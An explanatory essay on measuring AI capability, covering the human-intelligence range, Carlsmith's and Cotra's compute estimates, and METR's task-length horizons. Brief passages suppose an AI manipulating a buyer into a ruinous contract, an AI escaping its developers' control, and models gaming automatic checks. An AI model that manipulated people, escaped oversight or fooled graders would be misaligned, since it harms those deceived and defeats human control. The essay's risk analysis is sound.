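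Yudkowsky concluded from the growth of our ancestors' brains that improvements in how brains worked had raised the benefit of a larger brain, and that the value of extra thinking had not fallen off sharply. He also noted that brains grew about fourfold over some five million years, not a hundredfold. This counts against the claim that each steady gain in intelligence requires multiplying the hardware.

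The argument establishes less than it may seem to. Yudkowsky himself thought it showed the direction of the effect but almost nothing about its size. Evolution favors traits that lead to more offspring, and being cleverer doesn't always do that. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Yudkowsky uses as an example of extreme human intelligence, had one child. Extra thinking could also have become more valuable because rivals were getting cleverer, even if brains worked no better than before.

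Brains also didn't keep growing indefinitely. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so there was probably no strong recent pressure for size itself. Perhaps larger heads made birth too dangerous, though Yudkowsky doubted that humans are at that limit. Size is also a crude measure of what a brain does, and other researchers have tried to estimate how much computation it performs instead.

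The evidence makes it plausible that a modest change in brains led to a huge change in power, largely through culture. A modest improvement in AI would not necessarily have an equally large effect. That depends on how much AIs gain from extra computation and from sharing skills, which researchers can study directly in AI systems.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

The claim that AI will pass quickly from ordinary to brilliant human performance is easier to test, because AI has already covered that range in several games and one well-known visual task. The research project AI Impacts collected the dates when this happened.

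| Task | AI reached | AI later reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner level, 1957 | Superhuman level, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Checkers | Level of a good amateur, 1952 | World class, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner level, by 1987 | Superhuman level, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner level, 1998 | High professional level, 2018 | About 20 years |
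| Sorting ImageNet photographs into categories | Level of an untrained person, 2012 | Level of a trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

Most of these times are far too long to fit the idea that an AI could go from employable to superhuman in about a month. But they differ by a factor of 16, and much of that difference comes from how people chose the two ends of the range.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) based the lower end of the human range on five people, the researchers and a few friends. They were allowed five guesses per picture, and the median player was right 81% of the time. The upper end was the better of two people who had studied the categories, who was wrong 5.1% of the time. Hardly anyone sorts these photographs for fun, so nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after years of practice. Chess has had millions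 of players, and the best of them have set a much more demanding standard.

The chess figure also depends on the choice of end point. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but a program can win a match without being the stronger player overall. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore sets the end point at 2006, when a program was rated higher than any human. With Deep Blue's win as the end point, the crossing would have taken 40 years. The starting date comes from a graph in a 1999 book that gives no source for it.

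The early Go data are no better, because *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies partly on a programmer's informed guesses about early programs, which didn't play in tournaments and so had no ratings. In StarCraft, the comparison with humans depends on what counts as playing the same game. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional in 2018, but *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) notes that it compares less well with humans if it isn't allowed to give commands faster than a person can.

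The 49 years in chess also don't measure difficulty alone, because computers became vastly faster over that time and the number of people working on the problem changed. Progress within one project can be much quicker. Yudkowsky admitted to Ngo that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein was "a little broader" than he used to think, because DeepMind's Go programs had needed a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone, even with a method that improved with more computation. He added that the time needed to cross the human range seemed to be getting shorter, since Go had taken less time than chess.

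The table also doesn't match the chart because a beginner and a champion differ largely in practice, while the village idiot and Einstein are supposed to differ in ability. AI therefore spent many of the years in the table crossing a gap that an ordinary person could partly close by training. Among only people who had trained hard, the range would be narrower and AI would have crossed it in less time.

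Chess ratings allow a comparison by performance instead of years. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882 for the best player on record, and the best program had reached 3558 by July 2020. The human range therefore covered about 2,080 points, about three times the best program's lead over the best human. The first complete chess program seems to have played like a human beginner. In chess, then, the human range takes up most of the scale, with almost nothing below it, which is the reverse of what the chart suggests.

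### Why similar brains don't imply similar ability

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the strongest argument for the chart: "This whole line of reasoning is wrong." The argument is that all human brains have nearly the same design, so if a few small changes turn an ordinary brain into Einstein's, engineers should also need only a few small changes to make the same improvement in an AI.

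People may differ in ability because of damage. Each generation inherits new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If some of them affect the brain, people will vary in ability however difficult it is to design a better brain. Removing a random part from a car usually makes it worse, but this doesn't mean that adding a random part would make it better, or that the car was easy to design. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain can have almost the same structure as a healthy person's, yet nobody thinks that an AI as capable as the brain-dead person would be nearly as capable as the healthy one.

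AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds evidence that people's performance varies widely. In a 1957 study, the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the contestants scored 0 while someone scored 100. Such gaps may reflect training or motivation as well as ability, and AI Impacts doesn't claim to know how much is due to ability. It concludes that variation between people is weak evidence about whether AI will improve quickly or slowly.

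Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) found both Yudkowsky's argument and the historical data persuasive, and considered several theories that might reconcile them. The mutation argument seems enough to show that they don't conflict. Human brains can be almost identical while producing very different abilities, and only the difference in ability is relevant to how long AI takes to cross the human range.

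### Solving famous problems and miscounting mugs

AI Impacts' figures stop in 2020, and AI has since crossed the human range in mathematics much faster than in chess. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky expected that many people at the 10th percentile of intelligence could learn to multiply six-digit numbers if paid enough, which would make them better at multiplication than GPT-3. Less than five years later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

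Ngo had anticipated something like this in an argument based on Yudkowsky's own chart. He and Yudkowsky agreed that the standard way of training networks could produce some abilities without much general intelligence. Ngo argued that if the village idiot and Einstein are so close together, it would be a strange coincidence for the limits of such training to fall exactly between them. So an AI that did research better than the village idiot should soon do it better than Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that the limits were below the village idiot. The results in mathematics count against that, unless the models that produced them are generally intelligent. To decide whether they are, we would need to know what else a generally intelligent model should be able to do.

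*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 short questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, which vary a single puzzle slightly by, for example, changing the names or rearranging the picture.

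On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers then asked how often a model would get all four versions of a question right on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. By that standard, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

Some drop is inevitable, because one mistake in 16 answers makes the whole group count as wrong. If Astra's mistakes had been random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have given it a group score of only about 70%. It did better because nearly all its mistakes were on about a dozen questions that it repeatedly got wrong, even though it could answer other versions of them. One group of questions about the position of objects had a version that 15 of the 18 models got wrong at least once. The 18 models together failed 78 of 108 tries on that version, compared with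 11 of 324 on the other three.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Reasoning at length instead of briefly raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for consistent answers by 42 percentage points on mathematical tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. People did best on the visual questions and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

Individual people, working with pen and paper, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of four people could solve. The top five models did better on a single try, so the results don't show that the best models are still worse than people at simple things. Nobody tested whether people are consistent, but if their mistakes were random slips, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time.

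The test is also deliberately biased against AI. It includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a model fails on everyday requests. They are better evidence that different things are hard for models and for people.

### Why one line is not enough

This mix of great strength on some tasks and weakness on others that people find no harder is an *uneven ability profile*. Many researchers call it a "jagged frontier". Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that it makes a single scale of intelligence arbitrary. If one system is better at proofs and another at counting mugs, we can rank them only after deciding how much each skill matters, and equally reasonable weights can give opposite rankings. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem, because its rankings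 can depend on the choice of programming language.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, because every mind has blind spots and those of an unfamiliar mind will be unfamiliar to us. Humans, for example, can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. They also argue that a brilliant result in one area doesn't show ability in others. A person who has solved a famous problem in mathematics can surely count the mugs on a table, but a model that has solved one might not be able to.

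Current models therefore don't fit on the chart. They were never at the level of a chimpanzee, which can climb a tree but can't write an essay. They passed people at different tasks in different years, so there was no single date when they passed the "village idiot". One can still build a scale for a limited purpose, for example by ranking tasks by how long they take a skilled person, but a model's position on it describes only its performance on those tasks.

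Part of the comparison holds even without placing minds on a single line. Chess programs passed the world champion and kept improving, which shows that human ability isn't a natural limit. Chimpanzees beat toddlers at using a stick, but that skill didn't protect their forests from humans. Our species' history therefore makes it plausible that minds can gain enormous power over others without being better at everything.

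An AI's weaknesses make people safer only if a harmful plan requires abilities the AI lacks. A system that misreads charts could still persuade a buyer by email to sign a ruinous contract. If the deal required reading a chart, the system could ask someone to describe it.

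## The human brain's computation as a yardstick

Some researchers wanted to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, which comparisons with chimpanzees or Einstein can't show. They replaced "as intelligent as a human" with a quantity that engineers can buy, the number of arithmetic operations a computer would need to do what a brain does. Someone who knew that number and how quickly computing was getting cheaper could estimate when a developer would be able to afford that much computing.

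### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its job better than that of most of the brain. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one reports edges or movement in a small patch of the image. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he estimated that the retina processes about ten images per second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. A computer doing the same job would therefore need

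1,000,000 patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions per second.

This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec found some support in chess. Deep Blue had matched Garry Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that a human brain plays chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times as much computation, an efficiency of one third might have seemed plausible too.

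Moravec's figure also depended on how he converted brain tissue into computation, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the early 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and got 10^12 per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10^13. The figure rose to 10^14 when he scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina.

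Such errors shift the date less than one might expect. Moravec observed in 1998 that computer performance was doubling about every 12 months, and at that rate a tenfold error shifts the date by a little over three years. His adviser, John McCarthy, raised a more serious objection. He thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that AI researchers lacked the ideas to use them. If McCarthy was right, a graph of computer prices could not be used to predict when researchers would find those ideas.

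### Carlsmith's estimate

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, wanted a more careful estimate. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four estimation methods.

The first method is to count signals between neurons. One published estimate multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and by one signal per second, which gives 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs one operation to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^15 operations per second. The estimate is higher if the connections do something more complicated, and lower if much of the activity is irrelevant to the task. Carlsmith found it plausible that estimates of this kind fall between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second.

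The second method, Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina. Carlsmith gave it less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain. The third sets an upper limit based on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. At 20 watts, the brain can erase at most about 10^22 bits per second. The fourth compares how fast brains and computers move information, and Carlsmith discussed it only briefly.

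He concluded that it is more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21.

Saying that some amount of computation is enough to match the brain is a weaker claim than saying it is equivalent to the brain's. Carlsmith compares the problem of estimating that amount to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge across the river is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge, we might learn that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not whether a better design would need only half as many. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to unless we say what we want to know.

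Even the weaker estimate is uncertain. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists mapped their connections in 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Published estimates for simulating a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^43 operations per second, depending on whether the simulation tracks groups of neurons or single molecules.

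In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10^14 operations per second, and the largest supercomputers could do more than 10^17. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the hardware to run a human-level AI already existed, but nobody had the software. Developers now produce AI software by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished program. One program that needed 10^10 operations to classify a picture had taken 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

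### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, therefore tried to estimate the cost of training. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she drew several estimates from biology and called them anchors. The research group Epoch AI summarized her reasoning and figures in 2022.

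The *lifetime anchor* treats growing up as the brain's training. From birth to the age of 32 is about 10^9 seconds, so with Carlsmith's central estimate

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

Cotra's own figure was about 10^28. A low figure seemed unlikely because engineered machines are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. It would also have implied that AI systems in 2020 already had nearly enough computation to be transformative, which did not appear to be true.

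The *evolution anchor* includes the work of producing the brain's design by adding up the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. It assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, which gives a total of around 10^41 operations.

The three *neural network anchors* estimate how much computation it would take to train an artificial network that does as much computation as a brain. Larger networks need more training examples, and some tasks need longer examples. When a network is learning to negotiate, an example takes seconds if feedback comes after each sentence, but may take a year if the feedback is whether the contract made money. Cotra called this length the *effective horizon length*, meaning the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

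Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a critique of Cotra's report, quotes figures of 10^16 operations per second and 10^13 training updates. With examples that last 1,000 seconds, this gives

10^16 operations per second × 10^13 examples × 1,000 seconds = 10^32 operations

One-second examples would lower the estimate to 10^29, and year-long examples would raise it to about 3 × 10^36. Cotra named the length of the examples, which she calls the horizon length, as her largest source of uncertainty.

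The *genome anchor* also assumes a model that computes as much as a brain, but with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, fewer than a billion. Such a model needs fewer examples, but each would be long because evolution gets its feedback over years.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
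| Neural network, short horizon | Examples of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-like model specified as compactly as the genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

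Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

To turn this into dates, she projected how much training a developer could afford each year. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

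If each anchor were an exact threshold, the probability that a developer could afford a transformative model would be 30% once 10^33 operations were affordable, and would jump to 60% at 3 × 10^34, the medium-horizon anchor. That anchor therefore largely determines the median date. Ajeya Cotra instead gave each anchor a wide spread, which smooths out the jumps. She estimated a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. When she shared the draft in 2020, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux".

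### The 20-watt objection

Yudkowsky argued that no choice of weights could fix this method. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways, so comparing their wattage is useless. They also use computation in different ways, and Yudkowsky thought that comparing their computation seems better only because we know less about how they use it.

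A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, so the brain has to do a huge number of steps at once, while a chip can do a billion steps one after another. A fast machine that takes one step at a time can imitate a slow one that works in parallel, but the reverse is often impossible, so a chip may have ways of doing the same task with less computation. Yudkowsky was confident that people who really understood intelligence could build a human-level mind with less computation than the brain uses.

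He expected the computation required to depend mainly on how much researchers know. For someone with an unlimited computer but only the knowledge of 1960, the least computationally demanding way to produce a mind might have been to rerun evolution, which would take about 10^43 operations. By 2020 researchers knew how to train networks by small corrections, which he estimated had reduced the computation required by about ten orders of magnitude. Moravec and Cotra could graph the price of computing, but nobody could graph the growth of knowledge or say how much computation each advance would save.

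Cotra's projection allowed for better algorithms, so the dispute is about whether a steady rate of improvement can represent them. Yudkowsky applied such a rate to past progress. If the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computation that AlphaGo used a decade later. He didn't believe this, because in 2006 researchers couldn't yet train networks with many layers.

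The objection is convincing about the amount of computation but less convincing about using computation as the measure. More training computation has improved AI models fairly regularly, while giving a computer more watts without more operations would do nothing, so computation is a sensible quantity to track. But this doesn't show that the point at which AI becomes transformative is related to the number of operations in a childhood or in the history of life.

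### Defending the anchors as an upper limit

One defence is that the anchors only have to be high enough. Cotra imagines training one huge model by brute force, which is wasteful. If that would work, the date when someone can afford it is a rough upper limit, and any more efficient method would bring the date forward.

Yudkowsky replied that brute force might not work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design, trained in the same way, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. But he also thought Cotra's dates were too late. His essay is an invented dialogue, and his imaginary opponents object that these two criticisms conflict, because if brute force would fail, her dates could just as well be too early. Yudkowsky granted that the objection had some merit. He answered that the anchors provide very little evidence about dates, and that he expected AI sooner for other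 reasons.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered sceptics in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of their criticisms, including that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI in the way the report describes, but he still found the report useful for judging which forecasts would be surprising. The report projected that by 2060 developers could afford nearly the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing. By then they would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky therefore put the probability of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, and found it hard to understand estimates below 25% or above 75%.

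This only partly answers Yudkowsky. Plentiful computation makes a very late date for transformative AI less likely if computation is the main obstacle, and Karnofsky conceded that it probably isn't the only one. It also doesn't rule out an early date, because researchers could find a method that needs less computation at any time. Cotra had similarly thought that the model's probabilities were too low over the long run, since researchers would probably have found other routes by then, and too high in the near term, when there could be unforeseen obstacles such as regulation.

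### The anchors compared with actual training runs

GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020. Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022. That is more than the product of 10^15 and 10^9, but PaLM didn't transform the world. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold per year. At that rate, starting from GPT-3, the largest runs of 2026 would take around 2 × 10^26 operations.

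However, Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, and algorithmic efficiency has since increased about threefold each year. Together, the two trends multiply "effective" computation by 10.7 per year. At that rate, a run in 2026 would be equivalent to roughly 1.5 × 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Estimated size of the largest 2026 runs, in 2020 terms |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 15 times the anchor |
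| Neural network, short horizon | 1/700 of the anchor |
| Genome | 1/7,000 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 1/200,000 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1/70 million |
| Evolution | 1/700 billion |

These estimates extrapolate from two growth rates and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but that would hardly change how they compare with the anchors. Developers have probably passed the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave only 5%, and are still well short of the other five. Yet models trained on this scale have solved famous problems in mathematics, so at least some of the hardest intellectual work needed much less training computation than those five anchors suggest. However, the anchors were meant for AI that transforms the economy, which may take more computation.

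### Why the date now looks too late

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, according to Alexander. In February 2026 Alexander described 2050 as no longer plausible. By then, most forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Alexander attributes most of the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, came close on spending and the price of computation. But they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient per year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over six years, the first rate gives a fivefold improvement and the second more than 700-fold.

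Cotra took her rate mainly from a study of programs that recognize pictures. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match one early program, AlexNet, halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not practise directly on a task that nobody had achieved. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had written that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model.

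The assumed growth rate has a large effect on the predicted date. Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions implied that effective computation would grow about 3.6-fold per year, which is the actual growth in raw computation alone. At that rate, getting from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor takes about 21 years, compared with about 11 years at 10.7-fold per year. Cotra's median was later than 2041 partly because she expected growth to slow. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030.

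Nobody can score the original forecast yet. Cotra gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, and if it arrives in 2045 her median will look good. However, one of her assumptions has already failed. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late by the standards of most later forecasts, but Alexander doubts that he was right for the reason he emphasized. Training large networks has remained the dominant method. The main change in approach, letting models reason for longer before they answer, seems to Alexander too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. That change does make Yudkowsky's prediction about GPT-3's design hard to judge, since the models that went far beyond GPT-3 were not simply larger copies of it.

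The episode also shows why it helps to write assumptions down. Cotra's median exactly fit an old joke, noted by Yudkowsky, that experts always predict human-level AI in thirty years. But because she published her inputs, critics could replace the wrong one and see how the forecast changed, which they couldn't have done if she had said "thirty years" on instinct.

Yudkowsky worried that a long report full of alternative calculations would lend authority to a bad method. This is a real danger, because the assumptions that attract attention aren't always the important ones. Readers argued about the anchors based on nematodes and childhoods, but Alexander finds that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the result. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that the model used single fixed values for key inputs such as algorithmic progress. If Cotra had entered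 a range of values, the model would have given more probability to early dates, and the importance of algorithmic progress would have been easier to see.

### A cost estimate, not a definition

Even if Cotra's forecast had been perfect, "intelligence" would still mean something other than the amount of computation a brain does. Carlsmith treats human brains as doing roughly the same amount of computation, so by this measure Einstein and the village idiot are about equal. The $10,000 chip of 2020 roughly matched Moravec's figure for a whole brain, but it could do nothing intelligent without the right program.

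Carlsmith's and Cotra's reports both use computation as a proxy for a cost. Carlsmith asks how much computation is enough to perform the tasks a brain can perform. The tasks define what the machine must be able to do, and the number of operations indicates what it might cost to run. Cotra defines "transformative" by the effect on the world and uses the number of operations to represent the cost of training. Confusion starts only when someone reads "as much computation as a brain" as "as intelligent as a person".

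A proxy for the resources needed to build an AI system is useful in arguments about how much time remains to prepare for dangerous AI, but much less useful for judging what a given system could do. Two developers can each use 10^26 operations and get models of very different ability, because one has better algorithms or data. Laws with thresholds based on training computation have the same problem. By 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra was instead forecasting progress in terms of how long a human expert would need for the tasks that AI can complete.

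## The length of tasks AI can complete, in human working time

The measure Cotra turned to comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

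Hours have a true zero, so an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour one. Whether a model with twice the horizon is also twice as capable depends on how hours of human work relate to difficulty for an AI.

### Timing people and testing AIs

The January 2026 version of METR's test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that checks the result.

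METR paid professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and generally worked with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They could look things up online but for most tasks couldn't use AI assistants (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For the 29% of tasks without usable human times, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

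Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR's staff look for solutions that fool the checking program without doing the task. To summarize the passes and failures, METR fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two is the same step as going from one hour to two.

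Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. Its odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure, are 4 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 1 to 1 on eight-hour tasks. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, which together divide the odds by 4. On the curve, each doubling divides the odds by the same factor, so that factor is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer than an eight-hour one, so the odds there are 1 to 2.52, a success rate of 28%.

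This model would still fail a fifth of one-hour tasks and complete more than a quarter of tasks that take a person most of a working week, and a single horizon figure shows neither rate.

### What a 50% chance consists of

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length could mean that the model has an even chance on each task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR's results lie in between. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the remainder.

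The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In 83% of cases, an AI's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, with the chance of success given by the usual curve, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases.

Whether an AI that fails a task could succeed on another try matters for arguments about risk. Criminals who use an AI to break into computer networks may be able to let it try repeatedly, if failed attempts use few resources and nobody notices them. If each attempt has an independent 28% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 63%. But if the AI fails at certain tasks every time, more tries at those tasks won't help.

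For a system with only one chance to escape its developers' control, reliability would matter more than the 50% horizon. Nobody can measure the horizon at 99% reliability with the present tasks. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, estimated that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, no model could score 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

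### From minutes to a working week

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its summary for general readers, reported that the time a task takes a human strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. The summary suggested that this was because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step. The length of the longest tasks AI could complete had been doubling every six to seven months since 2019. Over the next nine months it grew about sixfold, doubling about every three and a half months.

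| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

METR soon ran short of difficult tasks. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with the new version, and the results generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months up to February, already describes the larger test as nearly saturated.

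Saturation widens the margin of error. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't, as Understanding AI explains, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. The results therefore give a rough minimum for its ability but little information about the maximum.

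In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The chart then did not change for six months while developers released stronger models, which METR had to judge by other means. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and concluded that it was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR based this conclusion mainly on information from Anthropic and on one difficult task, speeding up the training of a small language model.

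On 20 November, in an update for METR on the capabilities that matter for AI research, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a new version of the chart that includes much longer tasks. According to The Information, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

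These figures fit the earlier ones. Starting from 12 hours in early February, a doubling every 3.6 months gives 40 hours by the middle of August. That rate is roughly tenfold growth per year, compared with about threefold at the rate METR reported in 2025. At the older rate, METR had expected models to reach one month of human work, or 167 hours, in 2030. At the newer rate, they would reach it in spring 2027.

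### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also includes work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

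How bad the first result is depends on how many human researchers' proposals the same judges would have rejected. Still, both results support the same conclusion, and they have a plausible explanation. Reinforcement learning has worked best in programming and mathematics, where a program can check millions of answers. It is harder to apply to questions such as which research project to start, because the answer may take months to emerge and people may still disagree about it.

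METR chose its original tasks so that a program could score them, and developers can train their models on anything a program can score. Part of the rise in the horizon may therefore reflect how closely METR's tasks resemble the training. Kwa concluded that to avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on, which is hard. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

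### What the horizon does not measure

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in units of human time, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. When an AI completes a task that takes a person two hours, it is typically several times faster, partly because it can often write a program in one go and has less to look up. An AI could also work for days on something easy without showing a long horizon. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one.

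An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job, because the people METR timed knew nothing about a task beforehand. They resemble newly hired contractors more than employees who know the project well. An employee might take twenty minutes to fix a fault that takes a newcomer three hours, mostly spent learning how the software works. An AI that can replace those three hours of the newcomer's work may save the employee only twenty minutes.

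METR's tasks are also much tidier than most work. METR rated them on sixteen signs of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports an average of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. In the original study, AI agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

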